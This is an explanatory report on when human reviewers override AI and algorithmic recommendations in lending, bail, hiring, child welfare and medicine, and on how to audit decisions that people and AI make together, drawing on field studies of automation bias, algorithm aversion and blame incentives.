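# When people should override AI decisions, and how to audit decisions that people and AI make together

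## What is an override, and who decides what when people and AI share a decision?

Banks, courts, hospitals, employers and public agencies make many decisions about people using software that predicts things like whether a borrower will repay, whether a defendant will return for trial, or whether a scan shows a bleed. In this report, a *system* is any AI model, risk score or algorithm that produces a recommendation or a decision about a case, whether it uses machine learning or a table of points that a clerk could add up by hand. Often a person, the *reviewer*, has the authority to accept the system's recommendation or replace it. An *override* is a reviewer's decision that differs from the system's recommendation in a particular case.

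Laws often require that the reviewer be able to override the system's recommendation, but they seldom specify when the reviewer should do so. That leaves two questions: when to override, and how to tell whether the system and reviewer together decide well and fairly. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) posed a similar pair: what makes a decision ethical and responsible when an algorithm informs it, and whether people's actual decisions meet that standard. Green and Chen wrote that neither question had a clear answer. Work with hiring and banking professionals in a European Commission experiment also pointed to a need for clearer guidelines on when to override, according to the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025).

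Testing the system alone cannot show whether people get good decisions, because the outcome depends on the *joint process*, the whole sequence of machine and human steps that ends in a decision about a person. Canada's immigration department (IRCC) explains in *Uses of technology across the department* that a visitor-visa application may pass through a sorting tool, an automatic finding that the applicant is eligible, an officer's check on admissibility (security and criminal background) and the officer's final decision. An error or a bias can enter at any step, and a later step may remove it or make it worse.

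### What counts as an override

Credit scoring has clear terms for overrides. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of a US bank supervisor's manual on credit cards, describes a *cut-off score*, the lowest score at which the bank will lend. A loan officer who approves someone below the cut-off makes a *low-side override*, and one who refuses someone at or above it makes a *high-side override*. Judges also make overrides, though courts don't use these terms. According to research that Green and Chen review, judges in Kentucky and Virginia often overrode a risk assessment when it recommended releasing a defendant before trial.

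Under this definition, an override is any case where the person's decision differs from the system's recommendation, whatever the reason. A reviewer who clicks the wrong button has overridden the system, but one who studies a file for an hour and then agrees with it has not. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of how much thought went into the decisions, and it doesn't show whether the overrides helped. A *corrective override* replaces a wrong recommendation with a right decision, and a *harmful override* replaces a right recommendation with a wrong decision.

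People easily confuse overriding with several related acts, including appeals. In an appeal, the person affected by a decision asks for it to be reviewed. This can lead to an override if the reviewer replaces the system's recommendation, but an appeal can also undo an override. Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant whom the score favoured, and the bank reverses the refusal after the applicant complains. The officer overrode the system's recommendation, and the appeal restored it.

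Correcting the input data differs from overriding the recommendation. If a credit report lists somebody else's bankruptcy, the lender can have the entry fixed and run the score again, and the reviewer may agree with the new recommendation. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* treats inaccurate credit reports and subjective overrides as separate concerns, and they need separate remedies. An officer who approves the loan despite the false bankruptcy makes the right decision for this applicant but leaves the error in the credit report. An override in the FDIC chapter's sense brings in something that the scoring system does not consider at all. Relevant facts that the reviewer has and the system lacks are *extra information*.

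Switching an AI system off is different from overriding one of its outputs. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give a hospital example in which a radiologist changes an AI-generated report, while the clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and reports the fault to the vendor. Only the radiologist's change is an override, and it needs no more than a reason to think that one report is wrong. The suspension affects every later patient with those conditions and should rest on evidence of a pattern. European law also distinguishes the power to override an output from the power to stop the system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a 2026 paper on liability, finds both in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

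### Four ways of sharing a decision

Much writing on the subject distinguishes a human "in the loop" from one "on the loop", but authors disagree about what the phrases mean. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses "in the loop" for a human who does the task in place of the AI and "on the loop" for one who reviews the AI's output. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) count a person as in the loop whenever a decision cannot be made without that person's contribution. A clerk who must sign off on every output is therefore on the loop under the first definition and in the loop under the second.

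Baum and Laux offer a test that works without the phrases, based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision comes out, the person is a gate, as when the computer acts only once the human approves. If the system's output takes effect anyway, the person is a switch, as when the computer acts unless the human objects within a set time. The two designs can look almost alike on a screen.

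**The system advises and a person decides.** In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which rated people's risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision between custody and rehabilitation, but *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), reports that they frequently followed the tool. A reviewer who always accepts the system's recommendation produces much the same results as having no reviewer. The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it were deciding by itself.

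**The system decides unless a person intervenes.** Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories based on data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much support each person got, and it stood unless an adviser overrode it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says advisers had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when or how to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Under a default like this, anything that makes intervening slow or risky for the adviser makes the system's answer more likely to stand, even when it is wrong.

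**The system passes some cases to a person.** Canada's visitor-visa models approve the eligibility part of certain straightforward applications and send the others to officers for individual assessment. They cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began using them on online applications from China and India in 2018 and extended the approach to all other countries in January 2022, according to its *Question Period Note* (2026).

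When the model passes a file to an officer, it makes no recommendation, so refusing the application is not an override. IRCC says elsewhere that officers can overturn an eligibility finding, but since the automatic findings are all favourable, overriding one can only go against the applicant. Harm is more likely in the files the model did not approve, because an officer may take the hand-over itself as a bad sign, although IRCC says it trains officers not to.

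Designers choose which cases to pass to a person in various ways. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* describes the usual one, a trigger that calls in a person when the system's confidence is low. Some banks send applicants whose scores fall within a certain band to a person for review. With a confidence trigger, no one reviews the cases that the system gets wrong with high confidence.

**A person reviews after a complaint.** In US lending, an applicant turned down because of a credit score may ask the bank to reconsider. The FDIC's *Fair Lending — Appendix* tells bank examiners to find such requests and check that management handled them consistently across groups of applicants. The refusal has already taken effect by the time the reviewer sees it. The reviewer also sees an unrepresentative sample, because people who do not know they can complain are missing from it, and hardly anyone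 complains about a loan that the bank should have refused.

Organisations mix these arrangements. IRCC's visitor-visa officers receive some files with eligibility already approved and others without, and they make the final decision on both. For electronic travel authorisations, IRCC lets a rule-based tool give some applications final approval with no officer involved. Auditors of a joint process therefore have to establish, for each step, whether the person's or the AI's answer takes effect if nobody intervenes.

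### Errors, probabilities and the action threshold

A system that looks for something can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a case it flags although the thing is absent, and a *false negative* is a case it misses. The EDPS gives the examples of a bank that flags a legitimate payment as fraud, which annoys the customer, and a screening programme that misses a breast cancer, which may kill the patient. In lending, the system looks for applicants who will default, so a false positive is an applicant it marks as a likely defaulter who would have repaid, and a false negative is an applicant it marks as safe who later defaults.

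Most systems produce a score rather than a yes or no. Many scores only rank people, so a higher number means a safer borrower but doesn't show how safe. To weigh the two errors against each other, a lender needs *calibrated* probabilities, meaning probabilities that match actual outcomes. Among applicants with an estimated 10 per cent chance of default, about 10 in 100 should default. In an example from the FDIC chapter, a credit bureau's chart predicts that 1 in 20 consumers with a certain score will turn out to be bad accounts, while the bank finds 5 in 20. The score may still rank people correctly, but its probabilities are wrong for this bank by a factor of five.

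Calibration is a property of groups. A risk estimate of 10 per cent can be exactly right for a hundred applicants taken together, even though some of them are very safe and a few are about to lose their jobs. A reviewer with extra information can therefore improve on a well-calibrated system's estimates, if the reviewer can tell which applicants are safer or riskier than estimated.

The *action threshold* is the estimated probability at which the best action changes. The losses from the two kinds of error determine this threshold, as the example of an imaginary lending desk shows.

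### The lending desk

At this desk, the system estimates each applicant's probability of default and recommends approval or refusal. A loan officer, the reviewer, then decides. All loans are the same size, and each is either repaid in full or ends in default. A repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit, a default costs it 4 units, and a refusal earns nothing.

| | Applicant would repay | Applicant would default |
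|---|---|---|
| Approve | +1 | −4 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

If the probability of default is *p*, approval earns on average 1 × (1 − *p*) − 4 × *p*, or 1 − 5*p*. This is above zero when *p* is below 0.20, so the bank should approve below 20 per cent and refuse above it. The threshold is also the cost of a false positive (the 1 unit of profit forgone) divided by the sum of the two costs, 1 + 4. If a default lost the bank 9 units, the threshold would fall to 10 per cent.

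Miscalibration like that in the FDIC's chart would make the bank lose money on these approvals. At the predicted rate of 1 in 20, each approval appears to be worth 0.75 units, but at the true rate of 5 in 20, it loses 0.25. Approval is then the wrong recommendation for the whole group. The officer could override it for each applicant, but the bank would do better to recalibrate the score.

The bank's 20 per cent threshold leaves out the harm a refusal does to the applicant. A lender that counted this harm would set a higher threshold and approve more people. An officer can therefore disagree with a recommendation about either the probability of default or the threshold. Suppose the system recommends approving an applicant with a 12 per cent risk of default. One officer refuses because the applicant's employer is about to close, and the officer thinks the real risk is closer to 30 per cent.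 If the officer is right, the override saves the bank an average loss of half a unit. Another officer accepts the 12 per cent estimate but refuses because defaults look bad on an officer's record. This officer has found no error in the system and has replaced the bank's threshold with a private one.

Single outcomes make it hard to tell corrective overrides from harmful ones. Suppose 100 loan applicants each have a calibrated default risk of 10 per cent, and the bank gains 1 unit from each repayment and loses 4 on each default. If the bank approves them all, it can expect 90 repayments and 10 defaults, for a gain of 50 units. Now suppose an officer with no extra information refuses ten of them on a hunch. On average, one of the ten would have defaulted and nine would have repaid, so the refusals save the bank 4 units and cost it 9. Judged by outcomes, one override was corrective and nine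 were harmful, but the bank cannot tell which was which because it lent to none of the ten.

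## Do human overrides make decisions better or worse?

A bank may be able to find out whether its officers' overrides help on average, even if it cannot tell which ones were right. This requires comparing the results of officers and the system deciding together with the results the system would have produced alone, if every recommendation had stood. Many studies instead compare people who see a system's recommendation with people who don't. This measures whether the system helps the reviewer, but a reviewer can do better with a system than without one and still do worse than the system would alone.

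The field evidence is mixed. Overrides made decisions worse on average in one large bail court and probably at 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs. In another bail court, following the tool every time would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge imposed. Workers at a child-welfare hotline caught some of the errors in a faulty risk score.

### Bail decisions in two US courts

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. A points-based tool scores each defendant's risk of missing a court date and of being arrested again, then recommends release or detention. Judges may override it for any reason. In 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020, they overrode 18 per cent of the recommendations. They released 54 per cent of the defendants the tool recommended detaining, and detained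 12 per cent of those it recommended releasing.

Some judges may override the tool only because their action threshold is stricter or more lenient. To set such disagreements aside, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's misconduct rate, the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, with the rate the tool would have produced by releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which is called the *selective labels* problem. The researchers estimated that behavior using the court's nearly random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom release almost everyone.

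By this measure, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent of the usual rate. The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the tool. In the journal version, Angelova and colleagues report that these judges' overrides were both fairer and more accurate.

Nearly 70 per cent of the judges also did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random. The researchers estimate that if the court had released everyone, 14.7 per cent would have committed misconduct, compared with 15.9 per cent of the people whom judges did release. If that is right, the defendants in jail were on average less likely to commit misconduct than those released. This is the study's least certain result. The 14.7 per cent estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, and the 70 per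 cent share has one of 14 points, so the true share could be under half. The 90 per cent figure is firmer, and barely changed when the researchers weighted different kinds of misconduct by their cost to society.

The 90 per cent figure assumes that judges pursue only the aim the law gives them, which is to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Rambachan (2024) assumed less about what judges want and used data from a different set of pretrial cases. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, Rambachan estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is a minimum, so the true share could be much higher, but the estimate is much less critical of judges than the 90 per cent figure.

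The results of a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, were more favourable to human judgment. A judge there decides whether an arrested person must deposit money to be released (cash bail) or need only sign a promise to return (a signature bond). The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points-based tool that uses age and criminal history, contributes to a recommendation for one or the other. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40 per cent of the trial's cases.

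The judge's decisions differed from the PSA's recommendations in about 30 per cent of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions. A wrong decision is either cash bail for someone who would not have committed a new offence, or a signature bond for someone who did.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the PSA had decided every case. It would have imposed needless cash bail on more people than the judge did, and the differences in missed offences were mostly not significant. Llama 3, an older open language model given the same inputs, showed the same pattern. Neither system decided any cases, so the researchers could only calculate upper and lower limits on how each would have performed.

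Whether the PSA alone is worse overall therefore depends on the relative weight of the two errors. The judge was clearly better if a needless cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a missed offence. If the two errors count equally, the limits are too wide to show which is better. The researchers tried relative weights from a hundredth to a hundred, and the PSA alone was never clearly better.

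*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the trial's final report. The recommendations changed decisions. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, the share who received signature bonds fell from 58 to 45 per cent when the PSA was available. But neither new criminal activity (28 per cent of cases with the PSA and 27 per cent without it) nor time in jail changed significantly.

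Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have been poor at distinguishing risky people from safe ones in Dane County. Bail decisions may also hardly matter, because by their estimate the decision changes the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of arrested people. If so, neither following the tool nor overriding it could have changed crime or missed court dates by much.

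### Why the two courts gave different answers

The two bail studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Developed by the city and updated on its own defendants | PSA, developed with funding from a national foundation |
| Decision | Release or detain | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Performance of judges | Estimated across 62 judges | Reported as one average |
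| How researchers set the tool's strictness | Matched to each judge's release rate | Left as the tool recommends |
| Main outcome | Missed court date or new arrest | New criminal activity |

The tool's strictness probably accounts for part of the disagreement. Suppose a judge and a tool rank 100 defendants by risk in the same order, but the tool recommends cash bail for the riskiest 30 and the judge imposes it on the riskiest 20. Following the tool would lead to more needless bail and fewer missed offences. The Dane County method would record both differences. The mid-Atlantic method would first move the tool's cut-off to 20 and then find no difference. Some of the PSA's poor results may therefore come from the cut-off its designers chose, which a county could change without changing the score.

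The quality of the tool matters too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that comparisons between judges and algorithms may reflect how well the particular tool performs. In the mid-Atlantic city, the scores predicted misconduct among released defendants about as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model did. In Dane County, people with high risk scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low ones, and a judge has more to gain from overriding a tool that predicts so weakly.

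The two studies also count different things as harsh decisions. Angelova and colleagues treat defendants who pay their bail as released and those who can't pay as detained. The Dane County analysis counts cash bail as the harsh decision whether or not the person pays, so someone given cash bail needlessly may have to pay a deposit or stay in jail. Whether a study measured missed court dates or new arrests is less likely to explain the gap, because each team got similar results when it used other outcomes.

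Ben-Michael and colleagues describe a single judge, while Griffin and colleagues refer to several court commissioners. Both published their result as one average, which would not show whether one commissioner in ten was much better than the rest at overriding.

The Dane County trial found no improvement in a judge's decisions from showing a recommendation. The mid-Atlantic study can't confirm or contradict that result because it had no judges working without the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed a set of court studies and concluded that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

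### Hiring against the test

Hiring gives a clearer example of people who benefit from a system but would do better if they overruled it less. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) followed 15 firms that introduced an online test for jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The firms worried most about turnover, because the median worker stayed 99 days and spent several weeks of that time in paid training.

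After the firms introduced the test, new hires stayed about 25 per cent longer. To measure how often managers went against the test, the researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. On average, the 445 managers made 22 per cent of the exceptions they could have made. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when the researchers compared managers at the same location and adjusted for applicants' test scores.

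Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations made worse hires. The opposite should have happened if managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful that the test missed, so the researchers concluded that managers often overrule the test because of bias or mistakes. But a manager with a poor overall record may still have been right about some applicants.

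One weakness of the study is that the researchers saw who was hired but not who received an offer. A manager who offered the job to every green applicant, and hired a yellow one after they all declined, would appear to have ignored the test. The researchers tried to limit this by comparing managers in similar conditions, but they did not assign discretion at random. They also checked whether managers were choosing workers who would leave sooner but produce more. At the firms that recorded output per hour, they found no sign that exceptions raised it.

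### Catching a faulty score

The systems in the bail and hiring studies worked as designed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to study what reviewers do when a system malfunctions. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. It also flagged the highest-risk cases as "mandatory", and workers could decline to investigate those only with a supervisor's approval.

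For a time, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs, often because a database query wrongly returned zeros. Most of the displayed scores were still correct or close, but some were far off. The researchers recalculated what each score should have been and compared the workers' decisions with both the displayed and corrected scores, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

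The workers' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than they matched the scores on their screens. They sent 66 per cent of all cases with a mandatory flag for investigation, but 57 per cent of those the tool had flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases showing a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher for investigation, and around 30 per cent of the rest. Whether a score was too high made little difference to their decisions, except at the top of the scale.

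Later outcomes suggest that many of these overrides corrected errors. When workers investigated cases showing a score of 11 to 15, the county went on to provide services to the family in more than half of the cases with an underestimated score, against 15 per cent of the others. This evidence is imperfect because a social worker's decision to open a case is another human judgment, and nobody learned what an investigation would have found in the reports that workers screened out. For the mistaken flags, the comparison is with a corrected risk score, which may also be wrong about a particular child.

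The call workers had advantages that the bail judges lacked. They could hear the allegation and open the county's records, where the correct data were still visible, and they had done the job before the tool existed. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. So it is easier to see how call workers could detect a wrong score than how those judges could predict a defendant's behaviour better than a working tool.

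The hotline's experience gives good reason to keep human overrides, but little reason to rely on people to find faults. Workers still investigated more than half of the cases with mistaken flags, compared with about 45 per cent of all cases. Repairing the database query removed the cause of the mistakes for every later case.

### People, AI and both together

Experiments can compare a person alone, an AI alone, and the two together on the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 such experiments, most of which used traditional predictive systems. It reported differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), which lets researchers combine results scored on different scales. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone where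 people outperformed the AI, but where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

The newest figures cover generative AI, such as language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published them in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026, drawing on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review.

| Comparison | 2024 review, mostly traditional AI | 2026 review, generative AI |
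|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Positive numbers mean that the combination did better. In both reviews, people working with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, was better alone. The results are similar even though AI changed a lot between the two sets of studies.

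There are reasons not to read the −0.35 as the harm done by overrides. Many of the experiments involved writing or other creative work, where nobody accepts or rejects a recommendation. Results also varied enormously between experiments. The benchmark was hard to beat because it used whichever of the two scored higher in each experiment, and some of those winners were probably lucky. An organisation has to choose before it knows the scores. Finally, AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 review, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

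Only 171 of the review's 1,955 measured effects included a result for the AI alone. The other nine-tenths can show that doctors or analysts did better with AI, but not whether their changes to its answers helped. The review also excluded preprints, so its experiments probably tested models older than those now in use. If the pattern in the 2024 review holds, the gap between people working with AI and the AI alone will grow as models improve, unless people override less or use facts that the models lack.

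There is some evidence from medicine on that last condition. Angelova and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which AI predictions made professional radiologists more likely to reach the right decision, on average, only when the radiologists also had contextual information. Doctors' departures from written treatment guidelines, which resemble overrides, have a mixed record. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, were not justified by measurable differences between patients. But Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do, perhaps because they know more about when the guidelines don't fit.

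Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and the experiments differed in other ways, but it suggests that having a person recheck an AI's entire answer may be a poor use of that person's time.

### What the averages hide

The differences between the mid-Atlantic judges were too consistent to be luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and used the earlier half to predict the later one. For each additional percentage point by which they predicted a judge's misconduct rate would exceed the tool's, the judge's rate in the later half was 0.69 points higher on average.

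The better judges overrode about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The researchers' evidence suggests that they made better use of extra information. Frequent exceptions were a warning sign in hiring, but in this court a supervisor could not have identified the better judges by counting overrides, or by looking at years of experience, political affiliation or whether they had a law degree. Police experience was the only background characteristic that clearly mattered, and former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

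A rule based on the average effect of overrides can therefore block valuable ones. Suppose the lending desk has ten officers. Each month, nine of them lose the bank 3 units apiece through their overrides, and the tenth gains it 12, for a net loss of 15. Banning all overrides would eliminate that loss, but letting only the tenth officer override would gain the bank 12 units a month.

The bank would first have to identify the tenth officer. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge from nearly three and a half years, but their estimates were generally still too imprecise to show reliably how any one judge performed.

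## Why do reviewers miss errors and overturn correct recommendations?

Reviewers accept wrong recommendations and overturn right ones, and the same person may do both. They do so partly because they misjudge advice and partly because of the consequences they face for a mistake, which can affect the decisions of even those who judge advice well.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and selective adherence

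*Automation bias* means following a system's output when the available evidence shows it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing a category they believed a new AI product had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The AI was simulated and wrong unusually often, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is in hospitals, but it does suggest that experience gives only partial protection.

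More reliable systems may make the problem worse. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

*Algorithm aversion* means discounting a system's output even though it is more accurate than the available alternative. The *Third annual transplant AI symposium* report summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard about 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The AI model beat 78 per cent of them on a standard measure of accuracy, yet using it did not make them more accurate on average, because they gave its output too little weight. Seeing a system fail seems to encourage algorithm aversion. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people discounted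 an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it err, even when it still outperformed the human alternative.

*Selective adherence* means following advice when it fits what one already believes. Green and Chen asked 1,156 online participants how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested again, and showed most of them a risk score that did not use race. When the score was higher than people's usual unaided guess, participants who saw only the score moved halfway towards it for Black defendants but about an eighth of the way for white ones. If the usual guess was 30 per cent and the score was 50, their estimate would rise to 40 for a Black defendant and about 32 for a white one. Racial stereotypes are a likely explanation but not a proven one, because Green and Chen did not measure what participants believed beforehand. Judges may do something similar. Lee and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis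 of Kentucky bail cases, which found that judges more often replaced a lenient recommendation with a harsher decision when the defendant was Black.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease. They then saw an answer from CORA, an AI assistant that cites its sources, and could change their own. The physicians failed to adopt CORA's answer in 61 of the 171 cases where they were wrong and CORA was right. They gave up their own answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. Both failure rates are about 35 per cent.

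A loan officer shows automation bias if they approve an applicant with a good score even though the payslips in the file have stopped. Refusing a sound applicant because a similar score proved wrong last week is algorithm aversion. Accepting high risk scores for market traders while overriding identical scores for salaried staff is selective adherence.

The officer's override rate could still look ideal. Suppose 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong and the officer overrides 20, but only five of those overrides are of wrong recommendations. Fifteen of the system's errors remain and the officer adds 15 new ones, so 30 decisions are wrong instead of 20. Telling this officer to trust the system either more or less would reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other.

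### Missing the largest errors

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested whether people catch a system's worst mistakes. Its 292 participants, most of them students in Zurich, predicted how American pupils had ranked in a maths test. For each pupil, they saw nine facts and a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other could adjust it.

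The second group adjusted 63 per cent of recommendations and was slightly less accurate, missing the true rank by 18.0 percentiles on average against 17.4. They adjusted only 60 per cent of the least accurate quarter of recommendations, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64 per cent of the rest. They also made smaller adjustments to recommendations with large errors.

The study's design may explain part of this result. Participants had the same nine facts about each pupil as the model, and the model made large errors when a pupil did surprisingly well or badly for someone with that profile. Nothing on the screen would have revealed these errors. The child-welfare workers who caught faulty scores in Allegheny County, by contrast, could look up the correct data. Sele and Chugunova's result is therefore mainly a warning about reviewers who have no more information than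 the model.

Green and Chen's participants also had little information beyond what the score used. Each made 40 predictions, as percentages, about defendants or loan applicants. The researchers marked each prediction as 1 − (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the predicted probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect prediction gets 1, and a prediction of 50 per cent gets 0.75 whatever happens.

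| Average mark | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People shown the score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who predicted first, then saw the score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| People shown the score, then told each outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Score alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Seeing the score helped people, but they would have done better by copying it. Participants could not reliably judge how accurate they or the score had been. In the bail task, those who saw only the score relied on it less when it was more accurate. The participants were members of the public, so judges and loan officers might do better.

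How much reviewers say they trust a system is a poor guide to how they use it. In the pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), participants, mostly nurses, said they trusted the wrong recommendations less but still accepted half of them.

### What a mistake costs the reviewer

A reviewer may also follow a recommendation because doing so protects them from blame. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a policy change in Kentucky that separates this motive from the information a system provides. Bail judges there could already see each defendant's risk level. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, but it didn't change how risk was calculated.

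Lenient decisions for these defendants rose by 50 per cent. Part of that increase arose because the policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had previously ignored. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient bail by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, for whom the risk level gave judges almost no new information.

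Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation shares the blame if a released defendant commits a crime, which changes the judge's personal action threshold. Suppose a judge gives a weight of 4 to a released defendant reoffending and a weight of 1 to needless money bail. The judge will set money bail above a risk of 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. If a lenient recommendation reduces the first weight to 2 by sharing the blame, the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 2), or 33 per cent. Defendants whose risk falls between the two thresholds now avoid money bail, although the judge's estimate of their risk has not changed. The results fit this account, but Albright did not observe blame directly, and judges may instead have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the state expected.

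Reviewers could also leave wrong recommendations in place to protect themselves from blame. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people condemn harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. If accepting a recommendation feels like inaction, a reviewer risks more blame for a harmful override than for letting an equally harmful error stand. Albright cites a study showing that mistaken advice can affect courts. Calculation errors under sentencing guidelines made some recommended sentences too high or too low, and these errors changed the sentences judges gave.

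A score without a recommendation may have less influence. Lee and colleagues ran a field experiment at a selective US university to test whether uncertainty in a model's predictions affects admissions. Admissions officers saw one score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, with no measure of uncertainty. The researchers randomly chose which of two similarly accurate models supplied the score. The models gave different scores to 73 per cent of the 19,545 applicants. For these applicants, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by a statistically insignificant 0.42 percentage points.

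The experiment rules out effects much larger than one percentage point. But only about 4 per cent of these applicants were admitted, so even a one-point effect would matter to them. Officers used the scores as a rough guide to which files needed attention, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. They may have ignored the scores, or used them while discounting small differences. The scores gave officers no recommendation to blame for their decisions, which may be one reason the result differs from Kentucky's.

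The evidence on whether time pressure increases automation bias is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, cites one study in which people under time pressure relied more on automation and another in which they relied on it less. It also notes that automation bias occurs even when people have only one task, perhaps because the output is hard to check.

Many experiments give participants little reason to check anything. For example, online participants paid to judge strangers' risk of reoffending may want to finish quickly. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker automation bias, or none, when experts did tasks from their own jobs. However, the mammogram experiment shows that specialists doing familiar work can still follow bad advice.

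### Explanations, confidence scores, training and deciding first

**Explanations** help when they make an error easier to find. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. Green and Chen told some participants which facts had raised or lowered the risk score, but this did not improve their predictions. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

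CORA's citations had both good and bad effects. When CORA was right and the physician was wrong, physicians adopted its answer in 77 per cent of cases if they thought at least one citation supported it, and in 34 per cent if they didn't. When CORA was wrong and the physician was right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The physicians themselves rated whether the citations supported CORA's answers, so some of its wrong answers may have been more convincing regardless of the citations. Overall, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent after they saw CORA's answers and sources.

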